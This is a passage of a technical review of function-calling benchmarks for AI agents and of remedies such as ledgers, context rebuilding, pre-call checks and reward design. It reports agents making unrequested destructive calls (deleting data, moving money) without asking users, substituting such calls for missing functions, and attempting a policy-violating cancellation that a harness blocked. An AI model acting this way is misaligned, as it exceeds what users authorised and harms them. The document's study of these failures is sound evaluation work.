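Version 4 added 200 questions that require a web search and 465 about storing and retrieving information, for a total of 5,106, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*. It also tests how sensitive models are to formatting, but that doesn't enter the overall score, which EvalScope gives as

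```
overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live
          + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × hallucination
```

"Live" questions come from real users, "non-live" questions are curated, and "hallucination" measures whether a model refrains from making a call when no function fits. "Agentic" covers search and memory, which make up 13% of the questions but 40% of the score. The software counts any part that a tester leaves out as zero in the summary scores, according to the official download page on PyPI, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. A model tested without search and memory therefore can't score above 60%.

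On single-turn questions, newer models don't reliably score higher. In the 309-question sample that Patel and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest with ordinary JSON calls, at 86.4%. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 81.9%, while the three GPT-5.6 models from 2026 scored between 72% and 76%. GPT-4o is unlikely to be a better agent than the GPT-5.6 models, so at this level a score may depend on how closely a model's usual way of writing calls matches the reference answers.

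Conversations are harder. In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed an average of 64.9% of them across the four variants, and Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 49.1%. Kovalenko and Redchych had a budget of $100 and didn't test the larger Claude models, which they estimated would cost $87 and $193 per run. In the test by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.4 passed 77.3% of 150 individual turns, but each turn started with a correct history, so earlier mistakes couldn't affect later turns.

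### Unrequested actions and unanswered questions

BFCL does not penalize extra calls as long as the final data are right. A model that deletes a file and creates it again gets the same score as one that leaves it unchanged. The user's messages are scripted in advance and the model's questions get no answer, so a model that asks before making a payment and waits for a reply fails the turn.

To find out how often this matters, Kovalenko and Redchych ran all 128 functions, compared the data before and after, and found that 49 of them changed the data. Two people and two Claude models then judged which of the 49 were destructive, meaning that they delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act in the physical world. A function counted as destructive if at least one of the four judged it so, and 24 did. In the base reference solutions, 322 of the 734 turns contain a destructive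 call, and none of these calls follows a confirmation.

In 44% of turns, a model that stops to ask a question will fail, so the official score can't distinguish a cautious model from one that doesn't know what to do. This doesn't make the reference solutions reckless, because if a user writes "book the flight", a further question may not be worth asking.

Kovalenko and Redchych scored 11 open models and two Claude models again. This time, a conversation failed if the model made a destructive call that the reference didn't contain, or if it needlessly repeated a change. These are six of the results on the 200 base conversations:

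| Model | Official score | Stricter score | Unrequested destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5% | 68.5% | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 30 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 24.0% | 23.0% | 77 |

The ranking of the open models barely changed under the stricter rule, with a correlation of 0.98. This is only weak evidence that the scores can be trusted, because the models' official scores range from 0% to 77%, so losing a few points rarely changes a model's rank. The stricter rule can still change the order of models with similar scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked ahead of Llama-xLAM-2-8B under it in all four variants, although its official score is lower.

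Surprisingly, an open model with 8 billion parameters leads a current commercial model. The xLAM models are specially trained for function calling, like the models that did worst on ACEBench's incomplete requests. In BFCL's base conversations, making no call is the correct response in only three of the 734 turns, so always making a call barely lowers a model's score. When a needed function was missing, Llama-xLAM made 104 unrequested destructive calls and xLAM-2-3B made 129, often as substitutes for the missing function.

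The number of destructive calls depends on how "destructive" is defined. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 201 across the four variants under the broadest definition and 70 under one annotator's narrower definition, though the rankings hardly changed. Some of these calls may also be part of a valid solution that differs from the reference solution.

In a second experiment, the user could answer. A program said yes if the model proposed a destructive call that the reference also makes and no if it proposed a different one. When the model asked for clarification, the program repeated the request. The table shows the average over all four variants:

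| Model | Answers received | User never answers | User answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 116 | 49.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 122 | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 427 | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 3 | 70.1% | 71.0% |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 0 | 21.2% | 21.3% |

Of the eight models that took this test in full, only Haiku improved by more than chance could easily explain. It completed 29 of the 101 conversations in which the user answered it, compared with 11 of the same conversations when the user was silent. Qwen3-8B asked the user about as often, but after 38 yes answers it made the approved call only 11 times.

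Most of the useful questions were requests for clarification. Only 53 of Haiku's 1,402 destructive calls followed a yes from the user. No model completed more than six of the 712 conversations that require a destructive call while getting the user's confirmation for every such call. The prompts didn't tell the models to seek permission, so these figures describe their default behavior. Labeling the destructive functions in the schemas, still without telling the models to ask first, made no measurable difference.

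### When experts disagree with the checker

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 496 runs from four benchmarks and decide whether each agent had achieved what the user wanted. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases, or 18.5%:

| Benchmark | Scoring method | Model | Runs | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Final state and content of the reply | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
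| MCP-Atlas | Language-model judge | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Structure matching and final state | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Language-model judge | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Patel and colleagues attribute the 20% for BFCL to a mode that uses a judge model, but the audit tested BFCL's ordinary checks, which are done by a program. Scoring by fixed rules can therefore still produce wrong verdicts.

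In one τ²-Bench task, a user wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the *other* upcoming flights cost. The agent made all the expected calls, left the database in the correct state and answered $708, the sum of the two remaining reservations. The checker failed the run because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that includes reservations the user was canceling, so any agent that answered correctly would have failed.

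A second example is less clear. A user wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without making the returns. The run passed because the expected database was also unchanged. The experts called this a wrong pass, but the expected database may have been unchanged because the shop's rules didn't allow the returns. The audit's description is too short to tell.

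The direction of the errors matters as much as their number, because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out. On τ²-Bench, the checker wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three. Kimi's score was therefore too low by five runs in 112, or 4.5 percentage points, although nearly 10% of the verdicts were wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the other three benchmarks, so those scores can't be corrected the same way. For BFCL, they describe wrong failures caused by punctuation or by data irrelevant to the request.

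Repeating an evaluation can also change the score. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same 95 tasks and the same setup. The results ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. For comparison, if each task had an independent 69.4% chance of success in every run, the standard deviation would be

```
√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 4.7 percentage points
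```

So the scores varied about as much as they would if chance decided the result of each task in every run. Two equally good models, each tested once, would often score seven or eight points apart.

Part of this variation comes from the scoring. In every run, a language model writes new criteria for each task and a judge model applies them, so the same behavior may be judged more strictly in one run than in another. The rest comes from the agent, which doesn't act identically in every run. The audit can't separate the two because it didn't judge the same saved conversations repeatedly.

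Fixed checks reduce this problem but don't remove it. Kovalenko and Redchych compared pairs of BFCL runs by the same open model under different conditions, which turned out not to matter. Between 22 and 147 of the 800 verdicts changed from one run to the other, most of them for Qwen3-8B, which reasons before each call.

The audit is also limited because it ran only two models, one on each benchmark, and other models might produce more or fewer disagreements. The reviews took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per run. If all three experts read every run, each spent less than four minutes per run on average. The paper doesn't report how often they initially agreed, and it mislabels its flight reservation example as a retail task. Several of its authors work for a company, CoreThink AI, and the paper introduces a competing benchmark, Tool-Veritas. Tool-Veritas's verdicts matched the experts' in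 95.5% of 420 runs, but those runs used different tasks, so the result can't be fairly compared with those for the older benchmarks.

The overall rate is still plausible. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) reports a similar check on a sample of 140 runs, in which people agreed with its automatic scorer about task success 89.5% of the time. An error rate of around one in ten may be normal for this kind of scoring.

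### Wrong answers in CONFETTI

Even a perfect checker gives wrong scores if the reference answers are wrong. Agarwal and colleagues noticed such errors in CONFETTI, the set of human-written conversations that tests chains of calls. They had GPT-5 check all 506 entries against the conversations, and a person then accepted, rejected or edited its suggestions. They corrected 71 reference answers, or 14%.

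In 21 cases, the reference had the right function but a wrong value. For example, a user asked for the balance of a savings account, but the reference contained the checking account number, so a model that used the right earlier detail would have failed. In another 14 cases, the function was wrong. One reference booked a 4:20 PM appointment in Eastern time at 09:20 UTC instead of 20:20.

They also changed the conversation in 86 entries, almost always because a date lacked a year. A user might ask to fly "on the 25th of December", but the reference required 25 December 2023. A model that assumed a later year, or asked which year the user meant, would have failed. Altogether, 138 entries (27%) needed one or both kinds of change.

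More errors may remain, since the person saw only the entries that GPT-5 had flagged. CONFETTI is probably hard as well as faulty. Even with the corrections and the tolerant matcher, the best single model passed 48.1% of a sample of 52 entries, and all eight failed the same third of the sample.

### Which findings about earlier details hold up

Scoring errors do less harm to comparisons than to the scores themselves. Let s be the true success rate, a the share of correct runs that the checker fails, and b the share of wrong runs that it passes. Then

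```
measured score = s × (1 − a) + (1 − s) × b

measured gap between two conditions = (s1 − s2) × (1 − a − b)
```

Suppose a benchmark marks 20% of correct calls as wrong and 5% of wrong calls as correct. If the true success rate drops from 90% to 50%, the measured score drops from 72.5% to 42.5%. Both scores are too low, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30. Scoring errors that occur at the same rates in both conditions can therefore hide a real effect, but they can't create one.

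The main result of the shard experiment can be trusted because the reference answers were the same whether a model received the whole request at once or one detail at a time. The exact size of the drop in scores is less certain because strict scoring penalizes calls left over from early guesses. That penalty is often right, though, since in real use a leftover call might make a second booking.

The evidence that agents are inconsistent is also reliable when a program checks the final state. A wrong reference answer fails a correct run every time, so it can't by itself explain why an agent succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails on the next. That difference has to come from the agent or the simulated user. When a model judges the runs, the difference could also come from the judge.

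The logs show individual errors regardless of the score. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol read one identifier but submitted a different one in its call.

Other findings are weaker than they look. CONFETTI's low scores on chains of calls come from the uncorrected labels and shouldn't count as evidence of how well models pass on returned values. ToolTurns' judge may cause part of the drop in scores on follow-up requests. Differences of a few points between leading models are weak evidence of which one handles earlier details better.

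Checker errors especially affect success rates for whole conversations, because one wrong verdict is enough to fail the entire conversation. If a checker wrongly fails 3% of correct turns, an agent that makes no mistakes will pass only 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of four-turn conversations.

BFCL's scores can also make a model look better than it is, because they don't count wrong values that a service rejected before the model found the right one. When a service rejects a wrong access token, the model usually only has to make another call. But a wrong booking number may belong to another trip, which the service will cancel without an error.

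## What makes models use earlier details more reliably?

Developers can change the text a model receives, how the harness stores values, how the model is trained, or the checks a call must pass before it runs. Each change addresses a different failure, and some cause new ones.

### Removing the model's own messages

If a model's early guesses cause its later errors, the simplest remedy is to delete those guesses. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) kept all the user's messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a short placeholder, a method called assistant omission. It works when the user's messages contain the whole task. By the end of the playlist conversation, for example, the user has named both artists and both lengths, so the model's earlier playlists add nothing. On mathematics problems from the shard experiment, assistant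 omission recovered part of the lost accuracy.

Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of follow-up messages in public chat logs made sense without any earlier text. When earlier replies were omitted, a judge model rated the new replies modestly lower. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked better than omitting it, and often better than keeping the full history.

In one chat, the user asked for code that used the UMAP method, then asked to switch to another method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. Huang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 replies by GPT-5.2, and it flagged carryover of this general kind in 104. They then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated 96 of the affected replies. The problem disappeared in all 96. Some would probably have improved on a second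 attempt anyway, but the length of the earlier text clearly wasn't the cause on its own.

In an agent's conversation, omission also deletes function calls and their results. The travel assistant would lose the access token and the booking number.

### Rebuilding the request

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) proposes a method, AC3, that is meant to avoid this loss. Before the model replies, a second model, the analyzer, prepares a new context:

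1. It reads only the user's messages and the developer's instructions, and writes out the complete current request.
2. It compares the first model's earlier work with that request and lists what fits and what doesn't.
3. If it finds a problem, the harness replaces the conversation with the rebuilt request and the work that the analyzer judged correct.

The default version skips the first turn or two and replaces the context at most three times. The main test used GPT-5-mini on conversations from the shard experiment, and each method had to produce only the last reply. These are the percentages of correct answers:

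| Task | Full context | Omission | AC3 | Share of the gap that AC3 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 80% |
| Programming | 15.8 | 73.7 | 64.4 | 84% |
| Function calling | 34.8 | 82.6 | 61.3 | 55% |
| Database queries | 4.0 | 32.0 | 38.7 | More than all of it |

The test used at most 25 conversations per task, chosen because the model had usually failed them, so gains on typical conversations would be smaller. On all 107 database tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 75.7% with a version that had no limits on resets, 69.2% with omission, and 56.1% with the full context.

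The mathematics and function-calling results need more caution. In the mathematics test with three other models, 47% of the analyzer's outputs already contained the answer, and AC3 did not improve results on the rest. In the function-calling test, the rebuilt context repeated an instruction to list every call, which may explain part of the improvement.

Shortening the history alone doesn't help. Scores stayed the same or fell when a model summarized the database conversations faithfully without looking for errors. The model flagged no mistake by the assistant in any of 340 summaries, so the wrong assumptions remained in them.

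AC3 did not help with tool use. On 19 telephone-support tasks from τ²-Bench, with three runs each, the average success rates were:

| Model | Full context | Omission | AC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2% | 0% | 57.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78.9% | 0% | 71.9% |

Omission removed every function result, so the agents repeated their lookups until they ran out of steps. AC3's deficits are small enough to be due to chance, but none of its versions beat the unedited conversation on any model. It also adds two or three model calls to each turn it analyzes.

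AC3 discards nearly everything the model wrote instead of removing only the errors. When the researchers planted one false and one true statement in each conversation, it removed 97.6% of the false statements but also most of the true ones. A booking number would be kept only if the analyzer wrote it into the new context.

### Reviewers that inherit the errors

The analyzer must not see the model's replies while it rebuilds the request. In this test, the harness only added the analysis to the conversation and deleted nothing:

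| What the analyzer read when it rebuilt the request | Mathematics | Programming | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user's messages and the instructions | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| The model's replies as well | 40% | 11% | 8% |
| No analyzer | 60% | 16% | 4% |

When the analyzer was given the replies, it treated the model's assumptions as part of the request, and the second stage then checked the model's work against those assumptions. In two of the three tasks, this produced worse results than no review. Each result comes from a single run of 19 to 25 conversations, but drops of 40 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

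Telling the analyzer to rely only on the user's requirements didn't close the gap. The mediator that Liu and colleagues tested had a similar rule but recovered most of the loss, so the effect may depend on the model or the prompt. Withholding the replies is safer, but if a user writes "book the second one", an analyzer that sees only the user's messages can't tell which flight that is.

### A running list of confirmed values

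Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), in *LedgerAgent*, keep function results in a separate list, or ledger. After each successful lookup, an ordinary program stores the returned record under a fixed label. The harness adds the whole list to the context before every model output. For the travel assistant, it might look like this:

```
user               ana
flights.fl_204     Lisbon to Oslo, 14 March
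flights.fl_311     Lisbon to Oslo, 15 March
bookings.bk_5521   fl_311, paid with card_2
```

No model writes this list, so it can't contain a copying error or an invented value. It holds only what lookup functions return, so it leaves out details that only the user has stated, such as a new travel date. It would also leave out the result of book_flight, because that function changes data. To include bookings, the developer would have to add a function that looks them up.

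Uddin and colleagues combined the ledger with a program that checks calls before they run. In each pair of percentages below, the first is for the ordinary agent and the second for the agent with both additions:

| Tasks | Model | One attempt | All four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Kimi K2.5 | 69.0 → 74.0 | 44.0 → 52.0 |
| Airline | GLM-5 | 66.5 → 76.0 | 40.0 → 56.0 |
| Airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 61.5 → 63.0 | 36.0 → 40.0 |
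| Retail | Kimi K2.5 | 57.5 → 70.6 | 24.6 → 41.2 |
| Retail | GLM-5 | 61.0 → 67.1 | 26.3 → 35.1 |
| Retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 33.6 → 58.1 | 7.0 → 21.1 |
| Telecom | Kimi K2.5 | 90.8 → 76.5 | 71.9 → 64.0 |
| Telecom | GLM-5 | 80.3 → 75.9 | 50.9 → 62.3 |
| Telecom | MiniMax M2.5 | 81.8 → 74.8 | 53.5 → 58.8 |

All three models improved on the airline and retail tasks, but their single-attempt scores fell on the telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, customers also change settings on their own phones, so the list can be out of date until the agent checks again. That may explain the drop, though Uddin and colleagues don't test this explanation.

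The ledger probably helps even without the checks. On 20 telehealth tasks, where no checks applied, each model's single-attempt score rose by 7.5 to 10 points, although 20 tasks are too few to be conclusive.

Of the remaining failures, 70% were required actions that the agent never took and 20% were wrong arguments. Some agents handed the customer to a human when a payment problem came up, although the rules offered another option, and a list of facts doesn't fix that kind of mistake.

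The method needs no extra model calls. Its costs are a longer prompt and the work of defining labels and rules for each domain.

### Summaries before each call

A model can also write its own record. In *PARL-MT*, Chai, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a summary and a short plan before every call. The model then wrote the call from the summary and the user's current message, without the rest of the conversation. An exact string from earlier in the conversation, such as bk_5521, could therefore reach the call only if the summary contained it.

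To select training examples, Chai and colleagues gave each summary to a copy of the model they were about to train and kept the summary only if that copy could write the correct call from it. This is a good test of whether a summary contains what the next call needs, but it doesn't check for values needed later. However, a value missing from one summary can return in the next, because each new summary draws on the recorded calls and results.

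To vary the examples, they then had a model reword some summaries, mask words in them or change their values. Changing values seems risky when the summary has to preserve exact strings.

The gains were modest:

| Base model | BFCL, two of the four variants | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% → 10.3% | 16.6% → 23.9% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 60.5% → 61.4% | 25.5% → 31.5% |
| xLAM-2-8B | 69.3% → 70.1% | 46.7% → 51.9% |

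The paper describes the first BFCL result as a 25% improvement, which is accurate in relative terms but amounts to two percentage points. The τ-bench gains of five to seven points are more convincing. The method requires an extra model output for each action.

Summaries that permanently replace the conversation are riskier. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reprints an Anthropic prompt that calls for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't call for exact identifiers, but a developer can add a section for them, as Min and Chen did.

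How much it matters to keep earlier details in context depends on the task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that two models with context windows of a million tokens did about equally well whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. Saving the full earlier context to a file brought no consistent improvement over an ordinary summary. Agents on long tasks can often recover a lost value by opening a file or repeating a search, but a travel assistant that can't look up bookings can't recover booking details this way.

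### Values held in code

When a model writes its calls as code, the program can keep the values. *ProgAgent* (2026) describes a harness that stores function results in variables across turns and adds only the code and whatever it prints to the context. The travel assistant could write this in one turn:

```python
booking = book_flight(token, "fl_311", "card_2")
```

and this in a later one:

```python
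cancel_booking(token, booking["booking_id"])
```

The model never copies the access token or the booking number, but it still has to pick the right variable, and a clear name such as oslo_trip helps. The variables must also persist between turns, since their values are lost if the harness restarts the program.

So far, the clearest benefit of writing tool calls as code is that they use fewer tokens than ordinary calls. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports this reduction, along with similar or slightly better results.

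The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Patel and colleagues tested 14 models on 52 chains of 2 to 20 calls. Using code instead of JSON raised accuracy from 81% to 96% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 81% to 94% for Claude Opus 4.8, but seven models did worse with code. The averages were 85% for code and 88% for JSON, though code has the higher average if GPT-4.1 is excluded, because its scripts often failed from the line-break error. As in their main test, the functions returned no real results, so the test doesn't measure how much stored values help.

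### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training raises the probability of what it did in successful attempts. Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, use a reward R for a whole conversation that is either 1 or 0:

```
R = R_state × R_action

R_state  = 1 if the simulated service ends in the right state
R_action = 1 if every required call appears with the right values
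```

A model that books the right flight but skips a required lookup gets nothing.

The common training method GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards:

```
advantage of an attempt = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a score of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Such identical outcomes are often seen when a model has first learned to imitate correct examples, because its attempts then resemble one another.

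Zhong and colleagues deliberately make the attempts differ. They first train the model on good and bad conversations, each labeled with a marker for a high or low reward. During reinforcement learning, they give different attempts different markers, so that some are likely to succeed and others to fail. In use, the model always receives the high-reward marker. Scores on BFCL conversations rose as follows:

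| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 0% |
| Imitation, then ordinary GRPO | 48.8% | 35.0% |
| Labeled examples, then ordinary GRPO | 73.8% | 46.3% |
| Labeled examples, then GRPO with mixed markers | 85.0% | 48.8% |

The trained Qwen model beat Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 61.3%, but this doesn't make it a better agent in general. Judging by the percentages, the test set had only 80 conversations, and the good training examples came from the benchmark's own solutions. BFCL also builds four variants of each conversation, so a test conversation could closely resemble a training one unless the split kept the variants together. When Chai and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 200 newly generated examples, it gained two points. The methods differ, but the contrast suggests much of the larger gain came from learning this benchmark's functions and solutions.

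### Finding the step that caused a failure

A reward given at the end applies equally to every step, even though one wrong identifier may have spoiled an otherwise good attempt. A penalty on the step where an error appears can also be misplaced, because that step may only have used a value chosen earlier.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, divide the blame. In their example, a user wants item A and insists on paying by gift card:

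| Step | What the agent does | Judgment | Effect in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects item B, with identifier K72 | New error | Half of the penalty for the wrong item |
| 2 | Checks the stock of K72 | Inherited consequence | No penalty of its own |
| 3 | Keeps using K72 after a result reveals the mismatch | Missed correction | The other half |
| 4 | Switches to item A | Successful correction | A reward limited by the penalty for step 1 |
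| 5 | Pays by credit card | New error | A separate penalty |

A judge model reads the whole attempt to find possible errors. It then reassesses selected steps using only the information the agent had at the time, so that later results don't influence its verdict. The limit on the reward at step 4 keeps the agent from earning extra reward by making mistakes and then fixing them.

Diao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on tasks from τ²-Bench. ToolSandbox is another benchmark of tool use in conversations:

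| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 15.8 → 35.8 | 26.4 → 40.6 |
| BFCL conversations | 25.4 → 41.2 | 28.9 → 49.2 |
| ToolSandbox | 52.9 → 76.4 | 59.7 → 74.4 |
| ACEBench, agent tasks | 55.3 → 62.5 | 60.0 → 60.1 |

Three of these benchmarks were not part of training, so most of the improvement carried over to new functions, though the larger model improved little or not at all on ACEBench. On τ²-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.5 points higher than it did when rewarded only at the end. Just penalizing the first error produced about 70% of that gain. Finding the first error seems to matter more than the detailed accounting that follows.

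The user's next message can also help identify which step went wrong. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) score the agent's actions between two user messages by how the user responds. Confirming a result or supplying requested information counts as +1, a vague reply as 0, and a challenge or a request for clarification as −1. They compare these scores across attempts and add half of the resulting advantage to the advantage from the final result. The extra signal is useful because all attempts succeeded or all failed in 39% of the smaller model's groups and 31% of the larger one's, so the final result alone could not distinguish between those attempts.

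On nine sets of tasks from the τ-bench family, adding the reactions to the final reward raised the average from 34.7% to 40.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 42.5% to 52.7% for Qwen3-14B. Almost all of the larger model's gain came from two sets of telecom tasks. On the other seven, its average rose only from 43.7% to 44.0%. Random reactions brought no gain in a test with the 8B model, so the content of the reactions matters.

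These models probably did not become better at using earlier details. In most of the telecom tasks that only the model trained with user reactions solved, the other model had reached the limit on errors. In the example Zhao and colleagues describe, it made those errors by calling functions that only the customer could use.

The scoring also counts a change of mind as −1, so it penalizes the agent when a user moves a trip from 14 to 15 March. The simulated user privately labels each of its reactions, which real customers don't do.

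### Checks before a call runs

A harness can reject a call that conflicts with earlier results. Uddin and colleagues wrote 28 rules for this in ordinary code. In the airline tasks, the agent can add a flight to a reservation only if it appeared in an earlier search. In the retail tasks, an order must belong to the customer, and a refund must go to a payment method already on record. The harness lets a call through, returns it to the model with the reason for the rejection, or blocks it.

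For the travel assistant, part of such a check might be:

```python
def check_cancel(call, ledger):
    booking = ledger["bookings"].get(call["booking_id"])
    if booking is None:
        return "REVISE: look up this booking first"
    if booking["user"] != ledger["user"]:
        return "BLOCK: this booking belongs to another customer"
    return "ALLOW"
```

The first condition would also catch a miscopied booking number.

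In one τ²-Bench task, a customer demanded a refund for a basic economy ticket, though she had no insurance and had missed the 24-hour cancellation deadline. The model tried to cancel the ticket anyway. The harness read the ticket type, date and insurance from the ledger and blocked the call. The model then explained the rule to the customer.

These checks cover only the rules a developer has written and the records the agent has read. If the user has two valid bookings, the checks can't detect that the agent has picked the wrong one. To catch that error, the harness can require the user to confirm any call that is hard to undo.

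The harness should build the confirmation question from the stored record, for example "Cancel Lisbon to Oslo on 15 March?" If the model writes the question, it may describe the trip the user means while the call contains a different trip's number.

Asking users to confirm cancellations takes time, and users who see too many questions may start to approve them without reading. If 2% of cancellation calls name the wrong booking and users notice 90% of these mistakes when asked, 1,000 questions would prevent about 18 wrong cancellations. That is probably worthwhile for nonrefundable tickets.

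Uddin and colleagues didn't test confirmations. Kovalenko and Redchych found that models rarely ask for confirmation before destructive calls by default, so the harness would have to require it.

### Which remedy addresses which failure

| Failure | Most suitable remedy | Evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model builds on its own wrong guess | Rebuild the request from the user's messages | Large gains on split requests, none on τ²-Bench | Two or three extra model calls per turn, and lost function results |
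| The model overlooks a record it has read | A ledger of function results | Gains on airline and retail tasks, lower single-attempt scores on telecom | Setup for each domain, and outdated entries |
| The model miscopies a returned value | Variables in code | Fewer tokens, but no direct test of accuracy | A secure place to run code |
| A call contains an unknown identifier or breaks a rule | A check against earlier results | Tested mainly together with the ledger | Rules written by hand |
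| The model picks the wrong one of two valid bookings | Confirmation by the user | Not tested in these studies | An extra question each time |
| The agent skips a step or repeats an error | Training that assigns blame to steps | Gains of 14 to 20 points on τ²-Bench for small models | A judge model, simulated tasks and access to the model's weights |

The first two remedies could complement each other. A rebuilt request contains what the user wants but may lack function results, while a ledger contains those results but not the user's latest wishes. A harness could supply both, so the model would see the new date next to the flights it has found. None of these studies tests that combination.
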